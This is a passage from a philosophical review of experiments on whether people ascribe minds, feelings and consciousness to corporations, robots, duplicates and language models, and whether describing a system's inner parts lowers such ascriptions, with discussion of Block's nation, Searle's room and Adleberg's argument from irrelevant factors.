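Knobe and Prinz also wanted to know why people deny that corporations have feelings. The reason might be that a corporation is physically unlike a human being, or more specifically that it consists of other agents. Knobe and Prinz told people about a chair that a sorceress had given a mind. The chair thinks, makes plans and requests, and complains when someone carries out a request badly. Answers to "Can the enchanted chair feel happy or sad?" averaged 5.6 on a seven-point scale, while answers to the same question about Acme averaged 1.8.

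Knobe and Prinz favoured the second explanation, since a chair is also physically unlike a human. That explanation would apply directly to Block's nation and to Davis's robot with its offices full of staff. The important factor would be that the components have minds, rather than that the system has components. People would then object less to attributing a mind to a mill full of levers than to a stadium of students.

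The enchanted chair and Acme were not a fair comparison, however. Sytsma and Machery point out that the chair behaves like an individual, and that readers of a story about magic will probably assume it can show its happiness somehow. The chair is also stipulated to have a mind, and Acme is not. Knobe and Prinz acknowledged that they did not know whether people would ascribe feelings to a corporation under the same spell, which is the most important comparison for testing their explanation.

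### The company or its members

People who accept that a company believes something may be thinking of its managers. Phelan, Arico and Nichols (2013) tested this by asking people to replace a group's name with a pronoun. According to Reuter, people were more likely to choose the plural pronoun when the sentence ascribed a mental state, and it made no difference whether the state was an experience or something like a belief. Someone who changes "Microsoft wants a settlement" to "they want a settlement" may not be thinking of a single corporate mind.

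If people generally read the sentences this way, high ratings for Acme's beliefs are no evidence that people ascribe beliefs to groups. This reading might also explain Arico's result. Readers can guess who is "upset about the court's ruling" and why, but it is hard to think of an ordinary reason for a company's whole staff to be in excruciating pain. Pronouns are rather weak evidence for this reading, though, because many English speakers call a company "they" even when they think of it as one thing.

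People may also have been speaking figuratively about Acme. To test this for groups in general, Arico and his colleagues asked people to rate sentences such as "Some corporations want tax cuts" from 1 (figuratively true) to 7 (literally true). People tended to rate sentences that ascribe beliefs and desires to groups as literally true. This makes it less likely that people were speaking figuratively about Acme, but they may still have been thinking of its members, since a sentence like "The orchestra wants a pay rise" is literally true if the players want one.

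A parts description of Block's nation could encourage the same reading, by drawing attention to the citizens.

### Students in Hong Kong

Philosophers who cite Block's nation often treat the judgement that it has no experiences as common sense. In 2010, Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian suspected that it might be common sense only in some places. Their paper, *What Does the Nation of China Think About Phenomenal States?*, which the blogger Soyo_Kim (2025) quotes under the same title, cites earlier research by Kashima and colleagues. That research found that people in East Asia were far more willing than Westerners to ascribe agency to a group, and therefore more willing to regard the group as a single entity.

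Huebner, Bruno and Sarkissian compared students in the United States and Hong Kong, using a design similar to Knobe and Prinz's. Students in both places found it odder to ascribe experiences to groups than other mental states. But the difference between ratings of groups and individuals was smaller in Hong Kong, and Reuter notes that the cultural differences were significant.

The difference could be smaller because students in Hong Kong rated groups higher, rated individuals lower, or tended to avoid the ends of the scale. Whatever the cause, the finding makes it risky to generalise from one country. If a parts description lowered Americans' ratings of Block's nation by a point, people who are more used to thinking of groups as agents might start with a higher rating and lower it by more, or the description might not affect them at all.

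### Human and robot bodies, brains and processors

Corporations differ from people in so many ways that it is hard to tell which differences matter. In an article for Scientific American, Knobe raises the possibility that people ascribe phenomenal consciousness only to creatures with the right type of body, and suggests that robots are a promising way to test this. In another experiment from 2010, Huebner separately varied whether a character was a human or a robot and whether it had a human brain or a computer processor. Ninety-five people each read about one of the four combinations and rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that the character had a belief, such as that 2+2=4, and that it felt pain.

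People generally agreed that all four characters had beliefs, and their ratings did not differ significantly between characters. They were more willing to attribute pain to the human with a human brain than to the other three. Still, most did not deny that a human with a processor or a robot with a human brain felt pain. Of the 25 people who read about the human with a processor, 11 agreed that he felt pain, 8 disagreed and 6 did neither. For the robot with a human brain, 9 agreed, 7 disagreed and 7 did neither. Huebner counted the answers as well as averaging them because an average near the middle of the scale would have hidden this disagreement.

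Huebner concluded that people judge whether a system has beliefs by how it works, whereas their judgements about pain also depend on biology. The evidence for this contrast is weaker than it looks, because although a change of body or brain had a significant effect on pain and not on belief, a direct test found no significant difference between the two effects (p = .13). A second experiment, in which 109 people judged belief and happiness, showed the same pattern (p = .16). With about 25 people per combination, the study could detect only a rather large difference.

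Huebner's experiment separates the material from the outward form better than any comparison with corporations. However, saying that a robot has a processor doesn't explain what the processor does. Participants never learned how the processor or the brain produced an answer or a cry, so they were like someone who knows that Searle's Chinese room contains a rule book but not how the book is used.

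### A robot that sees red

Sytsma and Machery's 2010 experiment with the robot Jimmy was partly an answer to the problem with corporations, because a robot is an individual and can do the same simple task as a person. In one version of the story, Jimmy or an ordinary human had to find the red box among three coloured ones and put it in front of the door. In another, the red box gave the robot or the human an electric shock, and he did not try to move it again. According to Wyrwa, people then answered "Did Jimmy see red?" or "Did Jimmy feel pain?" on a scale from 1 ("clearly no") through 4 ("not sure") to 7 ("clearly yes").

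Reuter reports that people without philosophical training gave Jimmy average ratings of 5.15 for seeing red and 2.54 for feeling pain. People with a background in philosophy gave an average of only 3.48 for seeing red. Sytsma and Machery concluded that ordinary people do not group seeing and feeling pain together as experiences, and so do not share the philosophers' concept of phenomenal consciousness. A project to repeat forty studies in experimental philosophy included this one and again found a difference between philosophers and others.

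Several critics replied that "seeing red" is ambiguous. It can mean having an experience of red or just telling red from other colours, which a robot with a camera plainly can do. Sytsma has pointed out that the answers did not form the two clusters one would expect if people were split between these meanings. That is a reasonable argument against a split, but a single cluster would also appear if nearly everyone took the question to be about telling colours apart. In 2019 Sytsma and Ozdemir changed the question to "Did Jimmy experience red?", and the average answer was not significantly different. This is better evidence, but philosophers use "experience" differently from other people.

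The later version of the story that Sytsma prints lists Jimmy's camera, wheels and arms but describes the human, Timmy, only as "a normal undergraduate at a state university". The list could partly explain any difference in judgements about the two, and a fairer text would have listed Timmy's parts too.

The list of parts cannot by itself lower every ascription of a mental state to Jimmy, since most people say that he sees. It may even make them more likely to say so, because it includes a camera. It includes no part that registers damage, so people may deny that Jimmy feels pain because nothing in the story could produce it. If so, adding a sentence about pressure sensors might raise the pain rating. When Sytsma asked people why a simple robot could not feel pain, they tended to mention that it was metal, mechanical and non-biological. "Metal" refers to the robot's material, but "mechanical"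 might refer to how its parts work, so these answers mix two factors that an experiment on descriptions would need to separate.

Sytsma and Machery first suggested that people deny robots any state that feels pleasant or unpleasant, but Sytsma abandoned this after further experiments. He later proposed that people think of colours as being in objects and pains as being in bodies. On this view, people think Jimmy can see red because the red is on the box, but cannot feel pain because there is none in his metal arm. This fits a finding Reuter reports about soldiers who notice serious injuries only after a battle. Asked to choose, 70.2 per cent of participants said that the injured soldier has pain during the battle but does not feel it, and the rest said that he has none.

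If people think of pain as something in damaged flesh, they might deny it to Davis's giant robot without considering the telephone lines and office staff. Learning about the staff would then make little difference to their ratings, which would already be low. People might also answer "Is the robot in pain?" differently from "Does the robot feel pain?", even with the same description.

Reuter sees some consensus that what a thing is made of is central to whether people ascribe experiences to it, and names Wesley Buckwalter and Mark Phelan as dissenters. Their 2013 study of "feeling machines" defended a larger role for function. They have also used ghosts and spirits as cases. A ghost has no flesh, so if people readily say that one feels sad, they don't generally require a biological body before ascribing feelings. The dispute matters here because a description of a robot's parts usually specifies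 both what it is made of and what it can do. If function matters most, experimenters need to worry more about what readers infer about the robot's abilities than about what they think it is made of.

### Copied hamsters and people

People can doubt whether a robot or corporation really has the same organisation as a person. Stories about duplicates remove this doubt by stipulating that the organisation is the same. In a 2012 experiment by Hood and colleagues, children aged six to eight saw a machine that appeared to copy a live hamster. All the children thought the original hamster knew their name, but only about half thought the copy did.

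Forstmann and Burgmer (2015) adapted this for adults. They told people that the copy was 100 per cent identical to the original, then asked them to rate on a seven-point scale how far each hamster had certain attributes. Some were physical, such as having a scar, and others were mental, such as knowing when it is time to eat or being afraid of Mike, an intern at the laboratory. Average ratings for the mental attributes were 1.15 points lower for the copy than for the original, after the researchers excluded people who also gave the copy lower physical ratings. Forstmann and Burgmer concluded that adults intuitively separate minds from bodies.

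As Reuter objects, the copy's mental ratings were still well above the midpoint, so most people apparently thought that copying the body copied much of the mind. The analysis also combined knowledge with fear. The copy has never met Mike, so someone who thinks that fearing a particular person requires past contact with him could lower the rating without believing in a separate mind, for the same reason that Davidson gave about Swampman. Asking whether the copy would feel a pinprick would avoid this problem.

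Sytsma and Snater recruited 886 people by advertising a free personality test online, and asked each to imagine a duplicate of themselves. One group imagined an android that looked exactly like them and ran "a perfect computer simulation of the working brain". The other imagined a physical duplicate that scientists had built molecule by molecule. Both groups rated 25 statements about their duplicate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly). The materials are in Sytsma and Snater's *Supplemental Materials for "Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will"*. The table gives the average ratings for eight of the statements.

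| The duplicate would … | Android | Physical duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| understand English | 5.81 | 5.46 |
| see colours | 5.61 | 5.66 |
| think | 5.05 | 5.21 |
| be conscious | 4.70 | 4.79 |
| have emotions | 4.40 | 4.79 |
| feel pain when injured | 4.25 | 4.88 |
| have dreams when asleep | 3.98 | 4.41 |
| deserve human rights | 4.46 | 5.07 |

The android is close to what this report calls a functional duplicate, and people were generally inclined to ascribe a mind to it. Their average ratings were clearly above the midpoint for every statement except the one about dreams. After a correction for the number of comparisons, ratings of the android and the physical duplicate differed significantly on only three statements: that the duplicate would feel pain, be alive and deserve human rights. The average answers about pain differed by 0.63 points between the two groups, but individual answers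 varied far more, with a standard deviation of 2.28.

These results count against the view that ordinary people share Block's doubts about functional duplicates in general. They do not settle his own case, because the android has no citizens or radios in it and answers at a normal speed. Participants rated the android's dreams more than a point and a half below its ability to see colours. This difference also supports Reuter's suggestion that people may treat seeing as an experience only when they attend to what goes on inside.

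The moderate ratings of the physical duplicate are more surprising, because it has every molecule in the right place. It averaged 4.88 for pain and 4.41 for dreams. Reuter takes averages of 4.25 and 3.98 as strong support for intuitive dualism, but according to Sytsma and Snater's own figures, those are the android's. Even the duplicate's ratings may be lower than they would be with a more neutral text. Participants read that the scientists could not copy any non-physical aspect of a person, "such as a non-physical soul or mind", which practically invites them to wonder whether the duplicate lacks one. Nobody rated an ordinary person on the same statements, so we can't tell how much the copying lowered the answers.

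A result by Díaz (2021) also counts against a simple dualist explanation. Reuter reports that 81 per cent of Díaz's participants thought neural activity in a particular brain region fully explains feelings of pain. People who accept this have no obvious reason to stop attributing pain to a person when they hear about neurons. But agreeing with a general statement about the brain takes a few seconds, and may be quite different from reading how signals pass from cell to cell and then answering a question about the patient.

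### Differences between mental states and between countries

Across these studies, people are readier to ascribe beliefs, knowledge and colour vision to unusual systems than to ascribe pain or emotions. This pattern is too irregular to summarise as ascribing thought but not experience. Weisman and colleagues (2017) had people rate many mental capacities of a single thing, such as a beetle or a robot, and found that the capacities fell into three groups instead of two: bodily states such as pain, hunger and fear; pride and embarrassment; and seeing, remembering and choosing. Asking people only whether Block's nation sees colours would therefore reveal little about whether they think it feels pain.

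Wyrwa draws a more cautious conclusion than Sytsma and Machery about the philosophers' concept. He argues that to show whether ordinary people have it, researchers would have to ask about every kind of state that philosophers regard as phenomenal, along with mental states that they don't, and see whether people sort them the same way. If describing a system as parts lowers ratings of its pain, that is evidence about how people judge pain. It may not carry over to Block's broader question of whether there is anything it is like to be the system, since many participants may never have considered that question.

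In Sytsma and Snater's international sample, people in North America were more willing than others to say that the android would make choices (5.69 against 4.78) and have a personality (5.70 against 4.70). They were also somewhat more willing to say that it would feel pain, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the study of groups, by contrast, Americans distinguished more sharply between groups and individuals than students in Hong Kong did. Culture may thus affect judgements about one kind of system differently from judgements about another.

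None of the experiments varies only whether a system is described as interacting parts. Most of the sentences about Acme and McDonald's don't mention inner workings. Huebner varies the material, and the two hamsters have the same description but different histories. Jimmy's description lists his components and the description of the student he is compared with doesn't, but Jimmy is also made of metal. John's speech about Acme comes closest to such a test, because it describes how a warning passes from one department to the rest. To measure the effect of that description, Sytsma and Machery would have needed another group of students who heard John's definition of depression but were told only that the company had stopped its projects to reconsider its plans.

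## Experiments that describe the same system in different ways

No published experiment appears to have presented people with Leibniz's mill, Block's nation or Searle's room and varied only how it was described. The closest evidence comes from researchers who described some other system in two or more ways and compared people's judgements. These systems include people making decisions, an imaginary copy of a person, and the language models behind chatbots.

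### Decisions described as brain processes

You could explain why a woman handed in a lost wallet by saying that she thought about the owner, wanted to help, and planned a detour to the police station, or by saying that signals passed between groups of neurons until her leg muscles contracted. Nahmias, Coates and Kvaran (2007) compared these two kinds of explanation in *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Mechanism*. As Adleberg describes the experiment, some participants read about the protagonists in neuroscientific terms, while others read about "thoughts, desires, and plans in the agent's mind". Those who read the neuroscientific version were significantly less likely to say that the protagonists had free will or were morally responsible.

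Both groups judged human beings, so the difference between their judgements can't be due to people discovering that the system consisted of paper or radios. This makes the result the best evidence so far that describing someone's inner workings as a mechanism lowers *some* judgement about them. Adleberg suggests that such a description would lower ascriptions of any conscious state in the same way. But people can deny that someone acted freely while regarding them as fully conscious. For example, you don't kick freely when a doctor taps your knee, but you do feel the tap.

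This difference matters because of an explanation that Nahmias had proposed a year earlier. *Folk Fears about Freedom and Responsibility* (Nahmias, 2006) argues that people see a threat to freedom in any suggestion that our actions come from processes that bypass our conscious deliberations, plans and decisions. Such processes can bypass a person's conscious mental life only if the person has one, so a reader who thinks that neurons moved the woman's legs without any help from her thoughts may still believe that she had those thoughts.

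Adleberg quotes a participant who, in her view, denied that a mechanism could be responsible because it could not be conscious. But the participant wrote that people with "no conscious control" over what they do can't be responsible, because "it was the chemical reaction that did it". This objection is about control, so it fits Nahmias's explanation at least as well as Adleberg's.

People were not simply objecting to the idea that decisions have causes. In earlier surveys, Nahmias and his collaborators described universes in which prior events and the laws of nature determine everything, and between two thirds and four fifths of participants said that people in them act of their own free will and are morally responsible. In another survey, 99 students imagined the universe starting over and over from the same conditions. They said whether a lightning bolt would hit the same tree every time,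 whether a woman would always choose vanilla ice cream, and whether a woman would always decide to steal a necklace. Thirty answered yes to all three questions and 40 answered no to all three. Only 9 thought that the lightning would always strike in the same way but that the human choices could turn out differently. Few students, then, treated human choices as an exception to the way causes work, which suggests that the neuroscientific terms were a problem for some other reason.

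People may have learned something from those terms, or thought they did. Nahmias raises a related objection to the scenarios by Nichols and Knobe, who asked people to compare a universe where every event has a complete cause with one where human decisions are an exception. Only the description of the second universe includes the statement that a character "could have decided to have something different". Readers might infer that nobody in the first universe could have decided differently, which is a stronger claim than determinism. Similarly, readers of a text that mentions neurons but not deliberation may infer that deliberation made no difference. If people denied free will for that reason, they were judging what caused the action, and may have had no trouble thinking of a mechanism as having a mind.

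The experiment would need a different comparison text to test judgements about consciousness. The psychological version describes the whole system, but it also mentions thoughts, desires and plans. If the researchers then asked whether the protagonists had mental states, readers of that version would already have been told the answer.

### A duplicate called a zombie

Fischer and Sytsma (2021), in *Zombie Intuitions*, asked about consciousness directly and gave two groups stories that differed in only one word. In the story, future scientists scan a person's body and brain and build an exact copy, molecule by molecule. The copy behaves just like the original, but "all is dark inside". Half the participants read about a "duplicate" and the other half about a "zombie", which the story puts in quotation marks at first mention.

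Philosophers use "zombie" for an imaginary being that is physically identical to a human and behaves the same way but has no experiences. The idea appears in a well-known argument against the view that everything about the mind is physical. Fischer and Sytsma regard the two versions of the story as logically equivalent, since both describe the same body, the same behaviour and the same lack of experience. They still expected people to respond differently to the two, because most people know zombies from films.

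Their explanation is about how we understand words with several related meanings. A word quickly brings to mind the features we associate with it, as "tomato" brings to mind the colour red, and we normally suppress those that don't fit the context. Suppressing them is harder when one meaning is much more common than the others and shares some features with the meaning we need. In a sample of American English, over 80 per cent of uses of "zombie" had the film meaning. Film zombies have rotting bodies and eat people, and people tend to think of them as lacking conscious experience. To follow the philosophers' use, a reader has to keep the lack of conscious experience and suppress the other features. But features that usually occur together reinforce one another, so some of the unwanted ones stay active and affect the reader's judgement.

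The participants came from North America, had little or no training in philosophy, and took part in exchange for a free online personality test. Of 638 people, 247 passed an attention check and two questions about the story, leaving 122 in the zombie group and 125 in the duplicate group. Fischer and Sytsma report that the exclusions did not affect their key findings. The exclusions are still a reason for some caution, because a word that confuses readers could also make them fail the checks.

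People rated statements about the copy from 1 (totally disagree) to 7 (totally agree). The zombie group agreed more than the duplicate group that the copy would, for example, move slowly and have a lifeless face, although the story had just said that it behaves like the original. They agreed less with statements that ascribed consciousness to it. On three of these statements combined, the groups differed by half a standard deviation. The duplicate group's average was clearly above the neutral midpoint, while the zombie group's could not be distinguished from it.

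Fischer and Sytsma then looked only at the 188 people who agreed that the copy had a brain like the original's and denied that it behaved differently. The table shows how many of them disagreed with each statement about consciousness.

| The copy would … | "Zombie" (93 people) | "Duplicate" (95 people) |
|---|---|---|
| be capable of conscious experiences | 32.3% | 20.0% |
| have an inner mental life, with feelings and emotions | 39.8% | 20.0% |
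| be sentient and experience its surroundings | 31.2% | 15.8% |
| be such that there is something it would feel like to be it | 31.2% | 22.1% |

Fischer and Sytsma used one-sided tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction. The first three differences are statistically significant on these tests, though the first would narrowly miss the 5 per cent threshold on an ordinary two-sided test. The last difference is not significant on either test, and Fischer and Sytsma had evidence that many people found the corresponding statement hard to understand.

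This is a presentation effect on ascriptions of consciousness, and a fairly large one for a one-word change. It is less certain that the word "zombie" lowered these ascriptions. There was no baseline group, and "duplicate" could have raised them by suggesting that the copy has everything the original has. The answers about lifeless faces make it more likely that "zombie" lowered them, because ordinary people don't have lifeless faces and only the film meaning of "zombie" would suggest that the copy did. Both words may have had some effect.

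The word "zombie" may also have helped people understand the story. In a preliminary study, Fischer and Sytsma found that "all is dark inside" can also mean that someone is full of bad thoughts and feelings, in which case the duplicate would be conscious. Calling the copy a "zombie" hints that the phrase means something else, and readers could reasonably take the hint. Fischer and Sytsma reply that nothing in the story suggests that the average person whom the scientists copied was so gloomy. They also cite a study by Peressini, who asked students in plain terms whether there could be a person physically and behaviourally identical to them but with no inner experience. Only 12 per cent said there could, a smaller share than gave the corresponding answer in the duplicate group. This makes it less likely that the metaphor hid a widespread willingness to imagine such beings, but the percentages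 are not directly comparable because Peressini's question was about possibility.

Describing the copy's parts can't explain this result, because both groups read that scientists had built it molecule by molecule, and neither read how the molecules produce its behaviour. But the experiment suggests that the associations of particular words could also make a parts description lower ascriptions. People don't associate words like "cogs", "squiggles" or "little men" with minds, or they associate them with silly ones. Describing the same components and connections as "units" and "signals" could get a different response. If so, vocabulary would be responsible for part of the effect that Adleberg attributes to mechanistic explanation. An experimenter could measure how much by testing the same parts description in two vocabularies.

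### Language models explained as machines

The video experiment by Chen and colleagues addresses the question more directly, because the machine video explained how a system works. Participants watched the machine video, the tool video, the companion video or no video, then rated the mental capacities of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, on a scale from 1 to 7.

The narrator of the machine video explains that a language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word and adding it to the text, which then becomes the input for the next prediction. The narrator's example is the phrase "My favorite summer activity is going to the…". A mechanism called attention detects clues, such as the positive tone of "favorite" and the fact that "to the" probably comes before a place. The model then gives every word in its vocabulary a probability and picks one of the most probable,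 perhaps "beach". Like Searle's rule book, this explains fluent answers by a series of steps, none of which seems to require understanding.

Chen and colleagues found no reliable difference in ratings between the machine group and the group without a video. The machine group's ratings should have been lower if such an explanation makes people attribute less of a mind to a system. Only the companion video changed the ratings. People who saw it gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.44 for the group without a video and 2.40 for the other three groups combined.

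People apparently took in the machine video's explanation, even though it didn't change their view of the programs' mental capacities. They felt more positive about language models than people who saw no video (4.98 against 4.48) and more confident about getting the models to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70). In a second study, people who had seen the machine video were also especially reluctant to accept self-contradictory answers.

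A more serious problem is that many of the ratings were so near the bottom of the scale that they could hardly fall. Chen and colleagues used statistical analysis to sort the capacities into three groups, which they called cognitive, emotional and physiological. The averages for each group were as follows.

| Capacities | Companion video | Other three groups together | Largest possible drop from the other groups' average |
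|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 | 3.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 | 0.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 | 0.12 |

The name "emotional" is a little misleading, because this group includes thoughts, beliefs and intentions, which people in other studies ascribed quite readily to corporations. The low starting point therefore affects several of the states that matter most to the thought experiments.

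The cognitive ratings could have fallen a long way. But this group includes capacities such as doing computations, remembering things and having intelligence, and learning how a language model works gives people little reason to deny some of these. For example, a program that assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary is doing computations. So the capacities that an explanation was most likely to cast doubt on already had low ratings, and the explanation supports at least some of the capacities with higher ratings.

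The narrator of the machine video also uses some psychological language. He calls the first stage of prediction "context understanding", and explains attention by asking viewers how they would complete the phrase about summer. He suggests that perhaps they "paid attention" to certain words, and that attention in language models "works similarly". Viewers who accept this comparison have a reason to ascribe more of a mind to the program, which could have cancelled out any lowering effect of the video. The group without a video also presumably knew already that a chatbot is a computer program. The researchers were comparing a detailed mechanical explanation with a vague one, whereas someone who has only exchanged notes with Searle's room has no mechanical explanation at all.

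Even without these problems, the study could have missed a small effect. The average for the group without a video has a margin of error of about 0.15 points, and the other groups were each about the same size, so a drop of 0.2 points in the overall average might have gone unnoticed. The results count against a large drop in the cognitive ratings, at least for a five-minute video about a familiar technology.

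The evidence that the companion video raised ratings is stronger. Nine months later, Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to 604 new participants, who rated 10 of the original capacities, and the companion video had much the same effect. But in that video the narrator also says that language models learn to "understand human experiences", and the model appears as a robot instead of the labelled box used in the other videos. Viewers may have believed the narrator, and may also have taken the robot as a cue that they were dealing with an agent. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the companion video refers to, so viewers did more than repeat the narrator's claims. They may still have drawn conclusions from those claims, since it is reasonable to think that something that understands human experiences has other mental capacities too.

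In the second study, some participants rated the capacities after answering factual questions with the help of an imaginary language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Among people who had seen the companion video, cognitive ratings averaged 5.41 for those who had used Theta's answers and 5.83 for those who had not. The tool group showed a similar difference, but the difference was not reliable across all four groups together. Seeing a program contradict itself is a good reason to think less of its reasoning, so what participants learned explains the lower ratings better than a change in presentation does.

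### Outward signs and labels

Other researchers have varied the signs of a mind that people see, or told people whether a mind is there. These methods often clearly affect people's judgements, but they provide little evidence about the effect of describing a system's inner workings.

*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) reports that Kang and colleagues (2025) found people perceived more consciousness in text where a language model reflected on its own thinking or expressed emotions of its own. The same program can write text with or without these features, so a reader's opinion of it may depend on which of its answers they see. The 2026 paper suggests that when an ascription changes, we should ask whether the system changed as well. In Kang and colleagues' study, the program may be the same throughout, but its behaviour differs from one text to the next. Their result is therefore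 not a presentation effect, since behaviour is normally part of our evidence about a mind.

*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* also cites a survey by Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in which most participants thought there was at least some chance that ChatGPT has experiences. People who used it more often tended to ascribe more consciousness to it. This is only a correlation, and people who already think ChatGPT is conscious may enjoy talking to it more. In their replication, Chen and colleagues found lower cognitive ratings than nine months before (5.22 against 5.58) and suggest that people may have become more familiar with the technology. If both findings hold up, familiarity could make people less impressed by a program's intelligence but more inclined to think it has experiences, though neither study tested this.

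A more direct method is to label the system. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) described an AI as sentient, autonomous, both or neither. Calling it sentient increased the mental capacities that people ascribed to it more than calling it autonomous did. This result may not count against the AGENCY model, because reading the word "autonomous" may not trigger the quick inclination that eyes and movement do. People can also be expected to ascribe more of a mind to an AI after reading that it can feel.

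The opposite kind of statement can lower ascriptions. In *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (van Straten et al., 2020), eight- and nine-year-olds met a small humanoid robot, and an adult told some of them that it lacked such things as emotions and self-consciousness. Those children saw the robot as less alive and less like a human than the other children did, and trusted it less, but they did not feel clearly less close to it. The result shows mainly that the children believed the adult, at least to some extent.

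Van Straten and colleagues mention initial research that is more relevant to parts descriptions. It suggested that telling children about a robot's mechanical nature did not change how humanlike it seemed to them. The machine video also seemed to change people's views little. However, the children could see the robot moving and talking, and these cues may have been too strong for a few facts about machinery to overcome. Readers of Searle's description of the rule book have no such cues to weigh against it.

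### How much direct evidence there is

The table sorts these experiments by what they support. The last column shows whether the result is evidence that describing a system as interacting parts makes people less likely to attribute mental states to it.

| Experiment | What differed between groups | Result | Evidence of lowering by a parts description? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nahmias, Coates and Kvaran | Neuroscientific or psychological terms | Less free will and responsibility with neuroscientific terms | Indirect, since nobody rated consciousness |
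| Fischer and Sytsma | "Zombie" or "duplicate" | Less consciousness with "zombie" | No, but wording alone can apparently lower ascriptions |
| Chen and colleagues, machine video | An explanation of word prediction or no video | No reliable change | Weak evidence against a large effect |
| Chen and colleagues, companion video | A social presentation or no video | More mental capacities with the video | No, only of raising |
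| Kang and colleagues | Features of a model's text | More consciousness with self-reflection and emotion | No, only of raising by outward signs |
| Pauketat and colleagues | Labels such as "sentient" | More mental capacities with "sentient" | No, only of raising by a label |
| Van Straten and colleagues | Whether children heard that a robot lacks human capacities | Less humanlike perception | No, since the children heard the conclusion |

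Adleberg's hypothesis needs evidence from an experiment in which people read a mechanical explanation of a system, as in the experiment by Nahmias and his colleagues, and then judge whether the system has experiences or other mental states, as in Fischer and Sytsma's. Neither experiment does both, and combining their results wouldn't fill the gap. A neuroscientific explanation might affect judgements of freedom because it leaves out deliberation, and the word "zombie" might affect judgements of consciousness because of horror films. Neither reason would apply to a neutral account of how a person's nerves carry a pain signal.

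Of the researchers who measured mental ascriptions, only Chen and colleagues explained how a system works to one group and not to another, and they found no clear effect. This should make us somewhat less confident that describing a system as interacting parts generally has a strong effect on judgements about its mind. The result is weaker evidence about Block's nation, because people have definite opinions about chatbots but few have any about a billion citizens with radios.

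The results may also give the misleading impression that ascriptions are easier to raise than to lower. Most of these researchers studied machines, to which people ascribe few feelings, so the ratings had far more room to rise than to fall. An animal would make a fairer test. Most people readily say that a dog feels pain, so if Adleberg is right, describing the nerve pathways between its paw and its brain could lower their ratings by several points. None of these experiments tested this.

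## Whether a presentation effect discredits the judgement

Suppose someone ran the experiment with Anna and the nation, and found that describing either of them as interacting parts makes people less willing to say that it feels pain. A philosopher who denies that Block's nation feels pain could accept this finding and still keep the denial, since true beliefs often have odd causes. Adleberg thinks that the philosopher should give up relying on the intuition. Her *argument from irrelevant factors* infers that a judgement is no guide to the truth because something unrelated to the truth influences it. It has two premises and a conclusion:

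1. A mechanistic description of a system influences our intuitions about whether the system could be conscious.
2. Whether someone describes a system mechanistically is irrelevant to whether it is conscious.
3. So our intuitions about systems described in this way are no indication of whether they are conscious.

Adleberg thinks that if a theory implied that rocks are conscious, it would be reasonable to count our strong intuition to the contrary against it. But she compares the intuitions that thought experiments produce with moral judgements made in disgust. In experiments by Schnall and colleagues (2008), people judged characters in stories more harshly when the room smelled foul. The smell had nothing to do with the characters' behaviour, so someone who knows about this effect should be wary of moral judgements made near a bad smell.

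There is little direct evidence for the first premise, because hardly anyone has tested it on judgements about consciousness. Even if the premise is true, the comparison with disgust is doubtful, because the smell carried no information about the characters, whereas an account of the rule book is information about the Chinese room.

### The description and what it describes

The second premise is obviously true in the sense that the way a system is described doesn't change whether it has a mind. But a surveyor's report doesn't cause dry rot, and a buyer who learns about the rot from the report is still right to offer less for the house. Similarly, people who read a description of a system's parts respond to its contents as well as its style, and the contents may be relevant to whether the system has a mind.

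Adleberg supports the premise by arguing that any system, conscious or not, can have a mechanistic description, including a human being, whose behaviour results from the activity of a hundred billion neurons. So having a mechanism isn't evidence for or against having a mind. It doesn't follow that the kind of mechanism is irrelevant too.

The clearest example is a machine from Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block argued against the view that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything anyone says to it. By "intelligent" he meant able to think or reason, not clever.

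People could type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a large team of programmers listing every one in which one party's remarks are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what his Aunt Bertha would say. When a user types a sentence, a machine picks at random one of the listed conversations that begin with it and types the second sentence. After the user replies, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and types the fourth. This can go on for an hour, and the user may feel that they have been talking to a person. Block thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

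People who read how the machine finds its replies would surely be less willing to say that it thinks than people who read only the conversation. They would be right, like the readers who learned about the tape-recorded "ouch". If we dismissed their judgement because the description had influenced it, we would be dismissing the better of the two groups' judgements.

The machine could not exist in practice. Block considers the objection that it would need something like 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that it only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. His other example could happen in practice. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, playing black against the first and white against the second. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move in his game against the second, then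 copies the second's answer in his game against the first, and so on. His play in both games looks brilliant to anyone who doesn't know he is copying.

These examples don't show that every unfamiliar mechanism counts against a mind. Block also imagines Martians who behave just as we do but process information differently. For example, we might reason directly in our own language, while they first translate everything into an artificial one. He thinks concluding that they aren't intelligent would be crude chauvinism.

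The right conclusion about Searle's room therefore depends on what is in the rule book. Someone who pictures an enormous phrase book, with a Chinese answer printed beside each Chinese question, is picturing something close to Block's machine and has a good reason to deny that it understands. That reason no longer applies if the rules have the man calculate what each neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain would do next. Searle means his argument to cover any program, but a reader's reluctance to say the room understands may come from imagining one particular kind.

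Block's nation is a harder case because it is your functional duplicate. If functionalism is true, the fact that the nation is made of citizens and radios is no reason to deny it a mind, but if consciousness depends on biology, that fact is an excellent reason. So Adleberg's second premise, applied to the information in the description, is true of the nation only if something like functionalism is true. She can't assume this without begging the question, because the scenario was meant to test functionalism.

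She could avoid the difficulty by narrowing the argument. Her proposed experiment, in which everyone reads the same text but sees different pictures, would hold the information fixed and change only what people attend to. Attention is much more plausibly an irrelevant factor than information is. If the pictures changed people's judgements, the second premise would be hard to deny, and the question would be whether the conclusion follows.

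### What a denial is worth

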